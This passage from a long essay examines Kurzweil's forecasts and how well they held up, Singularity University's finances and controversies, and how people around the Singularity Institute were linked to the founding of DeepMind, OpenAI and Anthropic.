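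In his law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil claims that the doubling time *T* gets shorter because each advance provides better tools for making the next. In a 2010 talk transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the printing press took 400 years to reach everyone, the telephone 50 and the mobile phone seven. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first. No physical process can do that, and Kurzweil does not say that one will. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he expected a billionfold expansion of human and machine intelligence by 2045.

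Diamandis turned the lesson into advice for businesses. In *Bold* (2015), he and the journalist Steven Kotler described six stages, the "six Ds", for which the camera is a good example:

1. **Digitised.** An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, so that photographs became data and could improve as fast as electronics.
2. **Deceptive.** It had 0.01 megapixels. The next doublings, to 0.02 and 0.04, still looked like nothing.
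3. **Disruptive.** Ten doublings gave about 10 megapixels, enough to replace film.
4. **Demonetised.** Taking one more picture now costs almost nothing.
5. **Dematerialised.** The camera becomes part of a phone.
6. **Democratised.** Billions of people have one.

This is a good description of what happened to Kodak, which filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Its second stage is a serious weakness when it is used to predict winners, because a technology that will double thirty times and one that will fail can both look tiny at first. An investor who has learned to see small results as "deceptive" can go on funding a failure for a long time.

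### Growth that levels off

Few things double for ever. Bacteria in a dish run out of food, and a new product runs out of customers. Growth of this kind usually follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, slows down, and approaches a ceiling *K*:

*x*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*x*₀ − 1) · 2^(−*t*/*T*)).

Suppose the walker's road is only 1,000 kilometres long, and the steps shrink as the end gets near.

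| Step | One metre at a time | Doubling without limit | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 m | 1,024 m | 1,023 m |
| 20 | 20 m | 1,049 km | 512 km |
| 30 | 30 m | 1,073,742 km | 999 km |

After ten steps the two curves differ by about one metre in a thousand, far less than the error in most measurements of technology, so you can't tell from the data up to that point which curve the technology is following. By step 30 the forecasts differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

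Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that engineers start on a new one when the old one slows down. Calculating machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and finally integrated circuits, and the cost of a calculation kept falling throughout. This is a strong reply for computing, with about a century of evidence behind it, but the past pattern doesn't guarantee that the next technology will be ready in time.

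The argument for exponential progress is weaker outside computing. Kurzweil told the 2012 class that health had "become an exponential technology". The cost of reading a genome has fallen enormously, as he would expect, but the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Researchers call this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. A speaker at SU in 2010 expected gene-reading machines to sit next to the toaster in kitchens, and another thought that building a bacterium would be a school project within ten years. Cheaper data alone did not produce either.

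### Whose milestones?

Kurzweil also argues that acceleration is much older than computers. He lists milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, then plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago it happened. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line, and the time between milestones shrinks towards the present.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected thirteen lists of this kind of data for his own *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). The method only works if all the milestones are about equally important, and there is no way to measure the importance of fire against that of the transistor. Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his lists and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. He later accused Kurzweil of lacking scientific rigour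 and of mistaking the early part of S-curves for endless exponentials. In 2021 he tested the exponential trend against the previous twenty years. It predicted about five new milestones as important as nuclear energy or the internet, and he could not find one.

A reader could reply that large AI models are such a milestone, and that people in 2021 could not yet see it. This shows how much the method depends on judgement. Modis's curve has the same problem, because it also implies, from only thirteen lists, that the universe is about halfway through its life.

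Kurzweil was accused of picking convenient events. He replied that he had used fifteen lists, mostly by other people, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. So he didn't choose all the points himself, but everyone who wrote a list lived in recent times and knew more about recent events. If historians tend to remember one milestone from 1,000 years ago, one from 500, one from 250 and so on, the gaps halve each time and the chart shows history accelerating towards the present. Historians with the same habit in the year 1000 would have drawn the same chart, with history accelerating towards the year 1000. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2006.

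Other ways of counting give quite different results. Bownds (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted the *New York Times* on Jonathan Huebner, who found that innovations relative to world population peaked in 1873. American patents relative to the American population peaked around 1916. Huebner's choices are no more obviously right than Kurzweil's, but they show that the acceleration depends partly on what one counts.

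### Marking the forecasts

A simpler test is to check Kurzweil's predictions. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the years 2009 and 2019 in detail. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, split these descriptions into separate statements and asked volunteers, recruited mainly through LessWrong, to judge their accuracy.

| Forecasts | Judges | Result |
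|---|---|---|
| 108 for 2009 | Kurzweil | 89 correct and 13 "essentially correct" |
| 147 from several books, mostly for 2009 | Kurzweil, in a longer review of 2010 | 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially, 17 partially, 3 wrong |
| 172 statements for 2009 | Nine volunteers | Roughly as many wrong as right |
| 105 statements for 2019 | 34 volunteers | More than half of the judgements were plain "false" |

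Kurzweil rated his forecasts correct or nearly correct 94% of the time in his first count and 86% in his second. The volunteers put him near 50% for the same year. Some of the gap arises because Kurzweil counts a forecast as "essentially correct" if it comes true a year or two late, and because Armstrong divided the text differently.

More of it comes from how one reads the words. Michael Anissimov, who later worked for the Institute, wrote in January 2010 that several of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had failed, including one that people would commonly have computers in their clothing and jewellery. Kurzweil replied that people carried phones in their pockets, wore music players on their sleeves while running, and had computers in their hearing aids. He also complained that Anissimov had chosen a handful of forecasts out of 108. That complaint was fair, and Armstrong's method avoids the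 problem by including every forecast. Kurzweil's first reply is harder to accept, because most readers in 1999 would have imagined something more than a phone in a pocket, and forecasters usually do well if they can decide afterwards what they meant.

Armstrong thought that being right about half the time was pretty good for predictions ten years ahead. That is hard to judge, because no other futurist made a comparable set of 172 predictions for the same year. He had wondered whether Kurzweil would do better over twenty years, since a strong trend should eventually matter more than short-term accidents, but the predictions for 2019 were clearly less accurate.

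Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions described plausible technologies but dated them too early. He expected people to produce most of their text by dictation in 2009, and to use displays in their glasses or contact lenses routinely by 2019. Both technologies now exist. He was more accurate about chess, predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Errors in timing mattered at SU because it was teaching people to time investments and start companies, and someone who enters a market ten years early generally goes bankrupt.

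### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most important prediction is that machines will match human intelligence by 2029. Journalists sometimes confuse this date with 2045, his date for the Singularity. He told the 2012 class that in 1999 he had said it would take thirty years, when most experts expected fifty. He thought that by 2012 they expected about twenty. Thrun, asked about this afterwards, doubted that there would be a single event that could be dated. He saw a continuum that was already well under way.

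Kurzweil repeated the 2029 forecast in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). As of October 2026 it remains unresolved, but it looks much less eccentric than it did when SU began. AI systems now hold long conversations, write software and do original mathematics. Some forecasters expect human-level AI around Kurzweil's date, while others still put it decades later, partly because they define it more demandingly. His record is a reason to expect it later than he predicts. But AI has improved faster than most of his critics expected, largely because companies trained neural networks with far more computing power, whose growth he had extrapolated. He had also expected programmers to learn much of the necessary design by scanning and copying the human brain, but they have mostly managed without doing so.

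Ray Kurzweil has made one forecast with rules he cannot reinterpret. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people could not tell it from a human in a written conversation. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. They took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The bet requires a harder test, in which three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the real people.

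## How Singularity University earned its money

SU's main business is running courses for executives. A place on its five-day course costs about $16,000. SU began as a nonprofit that relied on sponsors as well as fees, became a company in 2012 or 2013, and had raised $54 million from investors by early 2018. It also tried to earn money from start-ups, news sites, foreign partners and a private club, with mixed results.

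### From nonprofit to company

SU's leaders were reconsidering its legal form by the summer of 2012. A spokesman said they had not made a final decision, but Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication about universities, reported that state records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. SU dates its conversion to 2012. Other accounts say 2013, when the company adopted "Singularity University" as a trade name. Both dates could be right if the company was registered some months before it took over SU's work.

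SU was a benefit corporation, a form California had allowed only since January 2012. Unlike a nonprofit, a benefit corporation has shareholders, who can receive profits and sell their shares. Its charter also binds it to a public purpose, which an ordinary company's does not, and its directors must weigh that purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The company must report every year on how well it serves the purpose, but generally only its shareholders and directors can sue if it neglects it, so a student who thought SU had abandoned its mission could not enforce it.

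Converting from a nonprofit to a private company let SU sell shares. It still asked for gifts, and described itself as supported by "generous contributions" from individuals, investor groups and corporate partners, as well as by memberships, programmes and events. Its finances also became harder to follow, because American charities file tax returns that anyone can read, while private companies need not publish their accounts. Outsiders therefore know what SU has charged and raised since then, but not whether it made a profit.

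*Singularity University plans massive upgrade* (The Kurzweil Library, August 2012) summarised SU's planned expansion. SU would attract people through a website and conferences, offer them more classes, and then provide laboratories for start-ups and teams from large companies. By December 2012 it had bought the Institute's Singularity Summit and Singularity Hub, a technology news site founded in 2008.

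SU also wanted a share in what its students made. Higher Ed Dive reported that new rules allowed it to demand part-ownership of software they developed there. It could also refuse to let alumni turn a project into a start-up if they were not "in good standing" or if the start-up conflicted with SU's mission. Some faculty thought this control would help SU keep up with technology, while others thought it would stop ideas from circulating. A small stake in one very successful company could be worth more than years of fees, but the rules also gave students with promising ideas a reason to keep quiet about them until the course was over.

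The plan included influencing elected leaders. As a charity, SU could not have taken part in election campaigns, but after the conversion it set up four super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they act independently of the candidates. According to the Center for Public Integrity, one of them was called "10^9+", after the students' assignment to help a billion people.

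### What an executive buys

In 2018, the technology news site GeekWire noted that SU talked about "faculty" and "alumni" but seemed mainly to hold seminars and train executives. A place on its main course, the next of which is planned for May 2027, costs $15,900, according to Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program*. The fee covers 23 sessions over five days at a hotel in Mountain View, California, and three meals a day, but not the room or travel. The days run from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m.

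The first day covers why exponential change matters, and still begins with the lesson about straight lines and doubling. The next two days cover particular technologies, such as energy, vehicles, finance and biology, and the last two cover how to apply all of this at work. A recent group toured the robotics laboratory at SRI International, where Douglas Engelbart's team had built the first computer mouse. In an exercise called the "futures wheel", participants take a trend and map its consequences, and then the consequences of those. In another, each team makes an important decision and then learns that the assumption behind it was false. The final day includes a workshop on "the Monday problem", or what to do when you get back to the office.

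At this price a session costs about $690. Much of the information is available for less, and SU holds a free monthly online discussion. Executives are presumably also paying for a week away from their usual work and the company of up to 119 other people in similar jobs. SU lists "trusted relationships with peers" among the course's main results.

The price of a Singularity University course has changed little since 2010, but the course has become shorter. Vance's 2010 article, reposted on the iTulip forum as *Singularity*, described a nine-day course for $15,000, at which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin appeared through a crude robot with his face on a screen. In 2019 a week cost $14,500, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits*. The present course lasts five days, so each day costs nearly twice as much as in 2010, a rise well above inflation.

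A full course of 120 people brings in about $1.9 million before group discounts. SU has announced two for 2027, which would bring in about $3.8 million if both sell out. It claims more than 15,000 alumni of the programme. Teaching that many at two courses a year would take over 60 years, so SU either ran far more courses in the past or counts people whom its partners taught elsewhere.

As evidence that the course works, SU reports that more than 92% of participants say it had a positive effect on their personal or professional development, and more than 80% say they could apply what they learned at their organisation. SU does not say how many people answered. Participants who have just spent a week and $15,900, often their employer's money, also have good reasons to call the course worthwhile. The figures suggest that customers were satisfied, but not that their companies made better decisions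 afterwards.

### Companies, partners and start-ups

SU also offered companies courses for their own staff, and in 2018 it named Deloitte and SAP among the organisations it worked with. In 2019 it bought Uncommon Partners, a consultancy co-founded by Amanda Manna. She had led work on stories about the future at the innovation laboratory of Lowe's, a chain of home-improvement shops. Manna now runs SU's business with large organisations, and one of the products it offers them is "Strategic Narrative".

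Abroad, Singularity University (SU) relied on partners to do much of the work. The partners it approves to hold its summits may also teach short leadership courses under its name. SU added partners in Brazil and Australia in 2019. Growing this way is cheap because the partner finds the audience and the hall, but it gives SU less control over what people hear.

Start-ups were a slower and riskier source of income. SU launched an accelerator, a programme that helps young companies grow, usually in return for a small share in them. In 2018 it was supporting 59 start-ups and nonprofits, and it announced that companies such as Getaround and Matternet had together raised $290 million. That money went to the companies, and SU could profit only if it owned shares and sold them for more than they had cost. Even Getaround, one of the best-known companies, kept losing money.

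In 2019 SU bought Futurism, a technology news site that had also sold weighted blankets, but by 2021 Futurism belonged to another media company. Singularity Hub survived and now mostly promotes SU to people interested in technology.

Abundance360 was aimed at richer customers. Diamandis founded it in 2013 as an invitation-only programme for people interested in fast-moving technologies and longevity, and it later became part of SU.

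SU's lecturers taught that digital goods can spread to billions of people at almost no extra cost, but most of these products depended on people talking in a room. Each additional course needed another hotel, another set of speakers and another 120 customers, so costs grew nearly as fast as income. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the blogger who calls himself Socrates argued that Wikipedia and Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online, did more to educate people for each dollar spent, and that SU had undoubtedly succeeded only in feeding its own growth. The comparison is a little unfair, because both are nonprofits that rely largely on donations. But his point about scale is a good one, and SU's investors wanted more of its teaching to go online.

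### The $32 million

On 15 February 2018 SU announced it had raised $32 million. The aircraft maker Boeing led the round with WestRiver Group, an investment firm near Seattle that had been SU's lead investor since 2016. Silicon Valley Bank, the Chinese tutoring company TAL Education and two smaller investors also took part. A spokesperson told GeekWire that this brought the total from two rounds to $54 million, so the earlier round had raised about $22 million.

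Singularity University's *$32 Million in Series B Funding, with WestRiver Group and Boeing* (2018) describes plans to spend the money on online courses, paid memberships, more foreign chapters, media partnerships and a new venture to support its start-ups. Most of these could grow without a matching increase in accommodation. SU put its "global ecosystem" at nearly 170,000, but this figure included companies, governments and universities as well as individuals, so it gives little idea of how many customers SU had. About 8,000 people had attended its international summits.

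The investors also took more control. Erik Anderson, WestRiver's chief executive, replaced Diamandis as chairman, though Diamandis stayed on the board as executive founder. Boeing put Bethany Tate Cornell, its vice president for leadership and learning, on the board (Boeing 2018). Boeing was also a possible customer, since it meant to explore special courses for its employees, and it considered supplying technical experts as teachers.

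Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, said at the time that "the world's biggest problems are also often the biggest business opportunities". A benefit corporation depends on something like this being true, because otherwise making a profit conflicts with benefiting the public. Matternet's move from remote clinics to hospitals in rich countries suggests that the two aims often conflict.

### Google and the free summer

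SU faced this conflict in its summer programme. Students paid $25,000 in 2009, but in later years they paid nothing because Google gave SU about $1.5 million a year, enough to cover 60 places at the original fee. The free course brought SU able people and some start-ups, but no income from the students.

Google ended its support for the programme in 2017, and SU suspended it. When it returned, students had to pay $30,000 for two three-week stays and a year of online networking. The programme was first called the Graduate Studies Program, then the Global Solutions Program and finally the Global Startup Program. The last name describes a narrower purpose than the second, since a person can work on a global problem without founding a company.

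The investors' $32 million equalled about 21 years of Google's grant, so losing the grant does not explain SU's later financial trouble. But the grant had paid for the part of SU that was closest to a charity, while the investors had bought shares in a business.

### The allegations of 2018

Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of SU on the day of the funding announcement, quoting alumni who thought SU was turning into just another organiser of conferences and executive seminars. EdSurge's *Singularity University Raises $32M But Faces Uncertain Future and a Troubled Past* (2018) covered both the funding and the investigation, and doubted that the new money would make people forget the old troubles.

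Nail sent Bloomberg a statement the next day and published it on 17 February. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) wrote that the article contained a number of errors and offered corrections to a few of them.

| Subject | Bloomberg Businessweek's report | The chief executive's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | It had withdrawn its money from the summer programme | It had reduced the money because SU had decided to redesign the programme. It still supported another start-up scheme and might reconsider after the relaunch |
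| Loss of 14 jobs | SU laid people off after Google's decision | SU had postponed the programme months before that decision, which left these staff without an assignment |
| Treatment of people | A former student alleged that a teacher had sexually assaulted her, and a former employee alleged discrimination over gender and disability | SU does not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices "consistent and compliant" |
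| Theft | An executive had allegedly stolen more than $15,000 | No specific reply |
| SU's past | The allegations covered several years | Many concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had no part in the present company |

Both sides agreed that Google's money had shrunk, the summer programme had stopped and 14 people had lost their jobs, but they disagreed about which came first. Nail's order of events is plausible, and the programme did come back in a new form, but he gave no dates or documents. In 2019 Bloomberg still wrote that Google had ended its support, not that it had reduced it.

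His other replies are less convincing. The company and its predecessor were separate legal entities, but Nail, Kurzweil and Diamandis had all held senior positions at both. The former student dated the alleged assault to 2013, around the time the company took over. An audit of employment practices would not normally cover a teacher's treatment of a student. Nail may well have been right that the people accused had left, which matters to prospective students but has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. His statement did not directly deny the assault or the theft.

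### Cuts, a new boss and an outbreak

On 12 November 2019, less than two years after the investment, Anderson told the faculty by email that Nail was leaving for other opportunities after eight years in charge and that SU would cut jobs. SU did not say how many, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was about 60 and that many of those affected heard the news while working at an SU summit in Athens. SU's spokesman said it was following the American law that requires companies with more than 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of such cuts. So the company had more than 100 employees and may have lost a large part of them.

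Anderson wrote that SU would try to attract more individual and corporate members. Members pay every year, whereas most executives take a course only once. That year SU also moved its headquarters to Santa Clara from the NASA site where it had started. In 2022 it sold Pioneer, its online learning platform, to Talespin, another company in which WestRiver had invested, even though online teaching had been the first item in the 2018 plans.

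Abundance360 embarrassed SU, a company whose customers pay for its judgement about science and medicine. In January 2021 Diamandis held a meeting of the programme in person in the Los Angeles area during a local stay-at-home order. MIT Technology Review reported the next month that most attendees had not worn masks and that Covid-19 had spread among them. Diamandis wrote that he had thought regular testing could create a safe bubble, and that he had been wrong. A second article in the magazine reported that he had then tried to sell the attendees treatments, which a Stanford professor of law and medicine called "quackery".

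### The company in late 2026

SU is still a private company and does not publish a list of its shareholders. WestRiver remains the lead investor and supplies much of the leadership. Anderson is executive chairman, and Aaron Vaccaro, a former vice president of his firm, has been SU's president since 2023. Singularity University's *Aaron Vaccaro* describes him as still an operating partner at WestRiver. A staff list from late 2025 names the entrepreneur Naveen Jain as vice-chairman of the board, Diamandis as executive founder and Kurzweil as chancellor, the post he held in 2009.

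Singularity University no longer lists the long summer programme that was once its centre. In July 2026 it offered individuals the executive course, Abundance360, a biotechnology programme, an alumni camp and three short online courses. It also offered companies custom programmes, the first on the list being an "AI Deep Dive". In 2024 it had also advertised a three-day course for leaders called "The Future of AI".

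AI takes up more of the executive course than it did of the first summer, when AI and robotics together made up one of ten subjects. In a recent timetable, about five of 25 sessions are mainly about AI. One covers how AI works and how to introduce it in a company, another its development from tools that generate text and pictures to systems that act on their own, and a third its use in teams. Rob Nail, back as a speaker, teaches executives how to judge which jobs AI threatens and redesign them so that a person and an AI share the work.

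The remaining AI session comes closest to the Institute's old subject. Alix Rübsaam, a philosopher who is SU's vice president of research, has participants build a simple AI and then see how it differs from what they intended. Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI goes wrong in the same way. An earlier timetable in Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* also listed a session by the AI ethicist Nell Watson on keeping human oversight of AI systems as they become more powerful and independent.

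SU's partners sell AI too. In June 2026 the South African one announced a "12-month journey" for executives, which Bizcommunity's *Singularity relaunches Executive Programme for a new era of leadership* sets out in four stages:

1. Learn what AI can do and where the company might use it.
2. Write a strategy and rules for its use.
3. Try it on real tasks.
4. Extend whatever worked to the whole company.

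Mic Mann, who helps run the South African business, said that short courses create awareness but not "nuanced understanding". Each stage takes one full day, so the year has four days of teaching, one fewer than the course in California. The gaps between stages may still be useful, because participants can try something at work and come back with better questions.

All of this treats AI as a technology that managers must learn to use well. One session covers Kurzweil's larger hopes for longer lives and the merging of minds with machines. But neither timetable mentions superintelligence, and "Singularity" appears in them only as the company's name.

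## Ties to the companies that build AI

People who had met through the Singularity Institute were building AI while SU was teaching managers to use it. These links are real, but the evidence for them comes largely from the memories of a few participants, and popular accounts tend to give the Institute a larger role than the evidence supports.

### DeepMind

The earliest link is Shane Legg, a New Zealander who later co-founded DeepMind. His first influence was Kurzweil. In 2023 Legg told TIME that he had read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer. He concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he has kept to that estimate. In 2002 he came up with the term "artificial general intelligence", unaware that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997. Legg and his former boss, Ben Goertzel, then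 popularised it.

Legg took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at IDSIA, the Swiss AI laboratory, where he wrote a thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". When he finished it in 2008, he won a $10,000 Canadian prize in the Singularity Institute's name, according to a speaker biography on the events site Upcoming. So people around the Institute knew his work before there was a company to invest in.

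In 2009 Legg was a researcher at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and had run a video game studio. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI, which few investors then thought possible.

Both Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that August. According to *Book Review*, a blogger's summary of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Peter Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 people, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel. It describes Hassabis walking into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco house and finding a chessboard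 in the living room, as he had hoped. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), he talked to Thiel about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but different strengths. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, and became DeepMind's first major investor.

Hassabis told the *Times* that he had been preparing for that meeting for a year. If so, Yudkowsky's introduction probably mattered less than people assume, because Hassabis would have looked for another way to reach Thiel. The Summit may have been harder to replace, because in 2010 there were very few places where two little-known researchers could tell rich people they intended to build a general AI and expect a friendly hearing.

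Thiel may not have been the main supporter of the DeepMind investment at Founders Fund. Mallaby says that Luke Nosek, another partner, championed it, while Thiel encouraged his partners to make unpopular bets, according to a summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby (Shortform, 2026). *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

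Jaan Tallinn's investment fund missed the company's first round and joined the second and third. Tallinn has corrected the common claim that he was a founding investor alongside Thiel. His fund ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth about $6.5 million at the price Google paid.

It is less clear how much the Institute's thinking influenced DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared the assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined an elite group of scientists working in a secluded research centre. This resembled the small team Yudkowsky had wanted, though the Manhattan Project was a more obvious model for both men. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's work on AGI safety. He would ask job applicants about the dangers of AGI to see how they reacted. But he told *TIME* there was a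 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028, and he thought many pessimists had ignored progress on teaching machines human values.

### Google

Thiel's investment led to another meeting about two years later, when Hassabis met Elon Musk at a conference run by Thiel's fund. The two had lunch in the cafeteria at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk explained that he wanted a colony on Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis said this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind.

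Musk then bragged about his stake to Google's co-founder Larry Page, according to both reviews of Mallaby's book. Metz and colleagues write that a demonstration of DeepMind's system playing Atari video games also caught Page's interest. Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money but rejected their conditions that nobody use the technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Google accepted both conditions and bought the company for $650 million.

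Google's other ties were mostly with SU, which it sponsored. Page had also spoken at SU's founding meeting. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had closer ties to the Institute. He spoke at its Summits in 2007 and 2012, and the leading AI textbook, which he wrote with Stuart Russell, has discussed Friendly AI since its third edition. This gave the Institute some respectability. The histories contain no record of him bringing the Institute money from Google or helping Google recruit the Institute's people.

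Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012, the month SU bought the Summit. By his own account, he had asked Page to invest in a company based on his new book about the brain, and Page persuaded him to do the work at Google instead. In *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post on her blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described believers in the Singularity as "infiltrating Google" and asked what would happen if they controlled such a powerful company.

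O'Neil's question was fair, but she treated the Institute and SU as one organisation. Her main evidence for close ties with Google was a *New York Times* article about SU. Her post appeared the day after the Institute gave up the word "Singularity". One commenter pointed out that Kurzweil was only *a* director of engineering, with many vice presidents above him. Kurzweil's team worked on language, including Gmail's suggested replies. Metz and colleagues don't mention him in their account of Google's part in the AI race.

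### OpenAI

On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

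The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) took Altman's compliment as a counter-attack, since Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for the end of humanity he expected. Yudkowsky probably did not want the compliment. But Altman's remark about DeepMind agrees with the other accounts, so he was not simply inventing it to tease a critic.

Altman's remark about OpenAI is harder to check because he gave no details, but he is the best witness to his own motives, and some evidence supports what he said. In February 2015 he published the first part of an essay that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In the second part, he thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts. According to Fortune (2025), Altman later told Bloomberg that people had been afraid to talk to him in 2014 because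 he wanted to start an AGI project. Someone in that position would have valued a community that had discussed AGI seriously for over a decade.

Metz and colleagues' account of OpenAI's founding is about Musk and Page and does not mention Yudkowsky. They write that at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that the best of many kinds of intelligence would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI was founded before the end of the year. However, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts the party in 2013, and if that is right, the quarrel can hardly have been the immediate cause of OpenAI's founding.

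Musk's second grievance was that he had tried to buy DeepMind and lost it to Google. On 14 August 2015 he hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX, which the entrepreneur Reid Hoffman also attended. Both men heard DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI helped organise a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Some people say Musk got the idea for OpenAI there, but Altman was not present and OpenAI began eleven months later, so this is weak evidence of a link between MIRI and OpenAI. Together, the accounts suggest that Yudkowsky's circle did a good deal to make Altman care about AGI, and that Musk's rivalry with Google and Hassabis better explains why OpenAI began when it did.

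### Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined Karnofsky's talks with Tallinn in 2011. He and Christopher Olah advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI, and both later co-founded Anthropic. Its founders therefore included people who shared the Institute's worry but had examined its technical programme and were not convinced.

Amodei was also there at the start of OpenAI, and he led its work on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. He thought the deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the matter, report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. A group of about 15 started Anthropic in 2021. Karen Hao's account of the break, in the chapter *Gods and Demons* of her book *Empire of AI* (2025), adds that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness as both a management fault and a danger to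 humanity.

Some of Anthropic's early money came from the Institute's old supporters. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, also invested. Tallinn has since expressed doubts about adding another competitor, even a careful one. Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who co-founded the company with him.

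More people probably reached the companies through the effective altruism movement. Hao cites estimates that movement-backed funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. The movement's online forums encouraged readers to take jobs at the leading laboratories, especially those that seemed to need watching, and the newcomers joined both Anthropic and OpenAI's safety teams. MIRI had helped build this audience but no longer directed it.

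### Did the warnings speed AI up?

The physicist Michael Nielsen has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI was to bring DeepMind and OpenAI into existence and speed up progress. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy repeated the idea in a 2021 interview without saying that he agreed. The possibility is unpleasant for the Institute, which had spent most of its existence warning about the kind of systems these companies build.

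The case rests less on the introduction to Thiel than on how people behave once they believe the warning. Those who think the first superintelligence will decide humanity's future can't comfortably leave it to someone they distrust. DeepMind's founders believed that they understood the risks and so were well placed to protect the world from them. Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google with DeepMind, and Amodei helped start Anthropic because he did not trust Altman with OpenAI. Each new company stated safety as a purpose, but also gave the others another competitor to worry about. Robin Hanson had feared this kind of rivalry in 2008.

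This competition affected at least one important decision. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had such a product but was not about to release it. Until then the companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's release.

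Safety research also made the products better. Hao lists three projects that began as safety work and later helped make OpenAI a commercial success: scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with size and data; code generation; and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Training then rewards the main model for answers that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published an influential version in 2017, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano was another of the advisers who had assessed MIRI and had been active on LessWrong. The method helps a model do what its users want, which is a modest form of alignment, and people will pay much more for such a model. Nate Soares gave roughly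 this reason, that safety research can also improve AI products, for keeping MIRI's own results secret.

However, the technical advance that made modern AI possible owed nothing to the Institute. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than researchers had expected. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered the three $12 million. Hinton then held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. DeepMind dropped out early, and Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he and his students wanted to work for Google. The three had no product, but the final bid was nearly 20 times what Thiel's side had put into DeepMind. Companies willing to pay that much would very likely have built large AI laboratories without the Institute.

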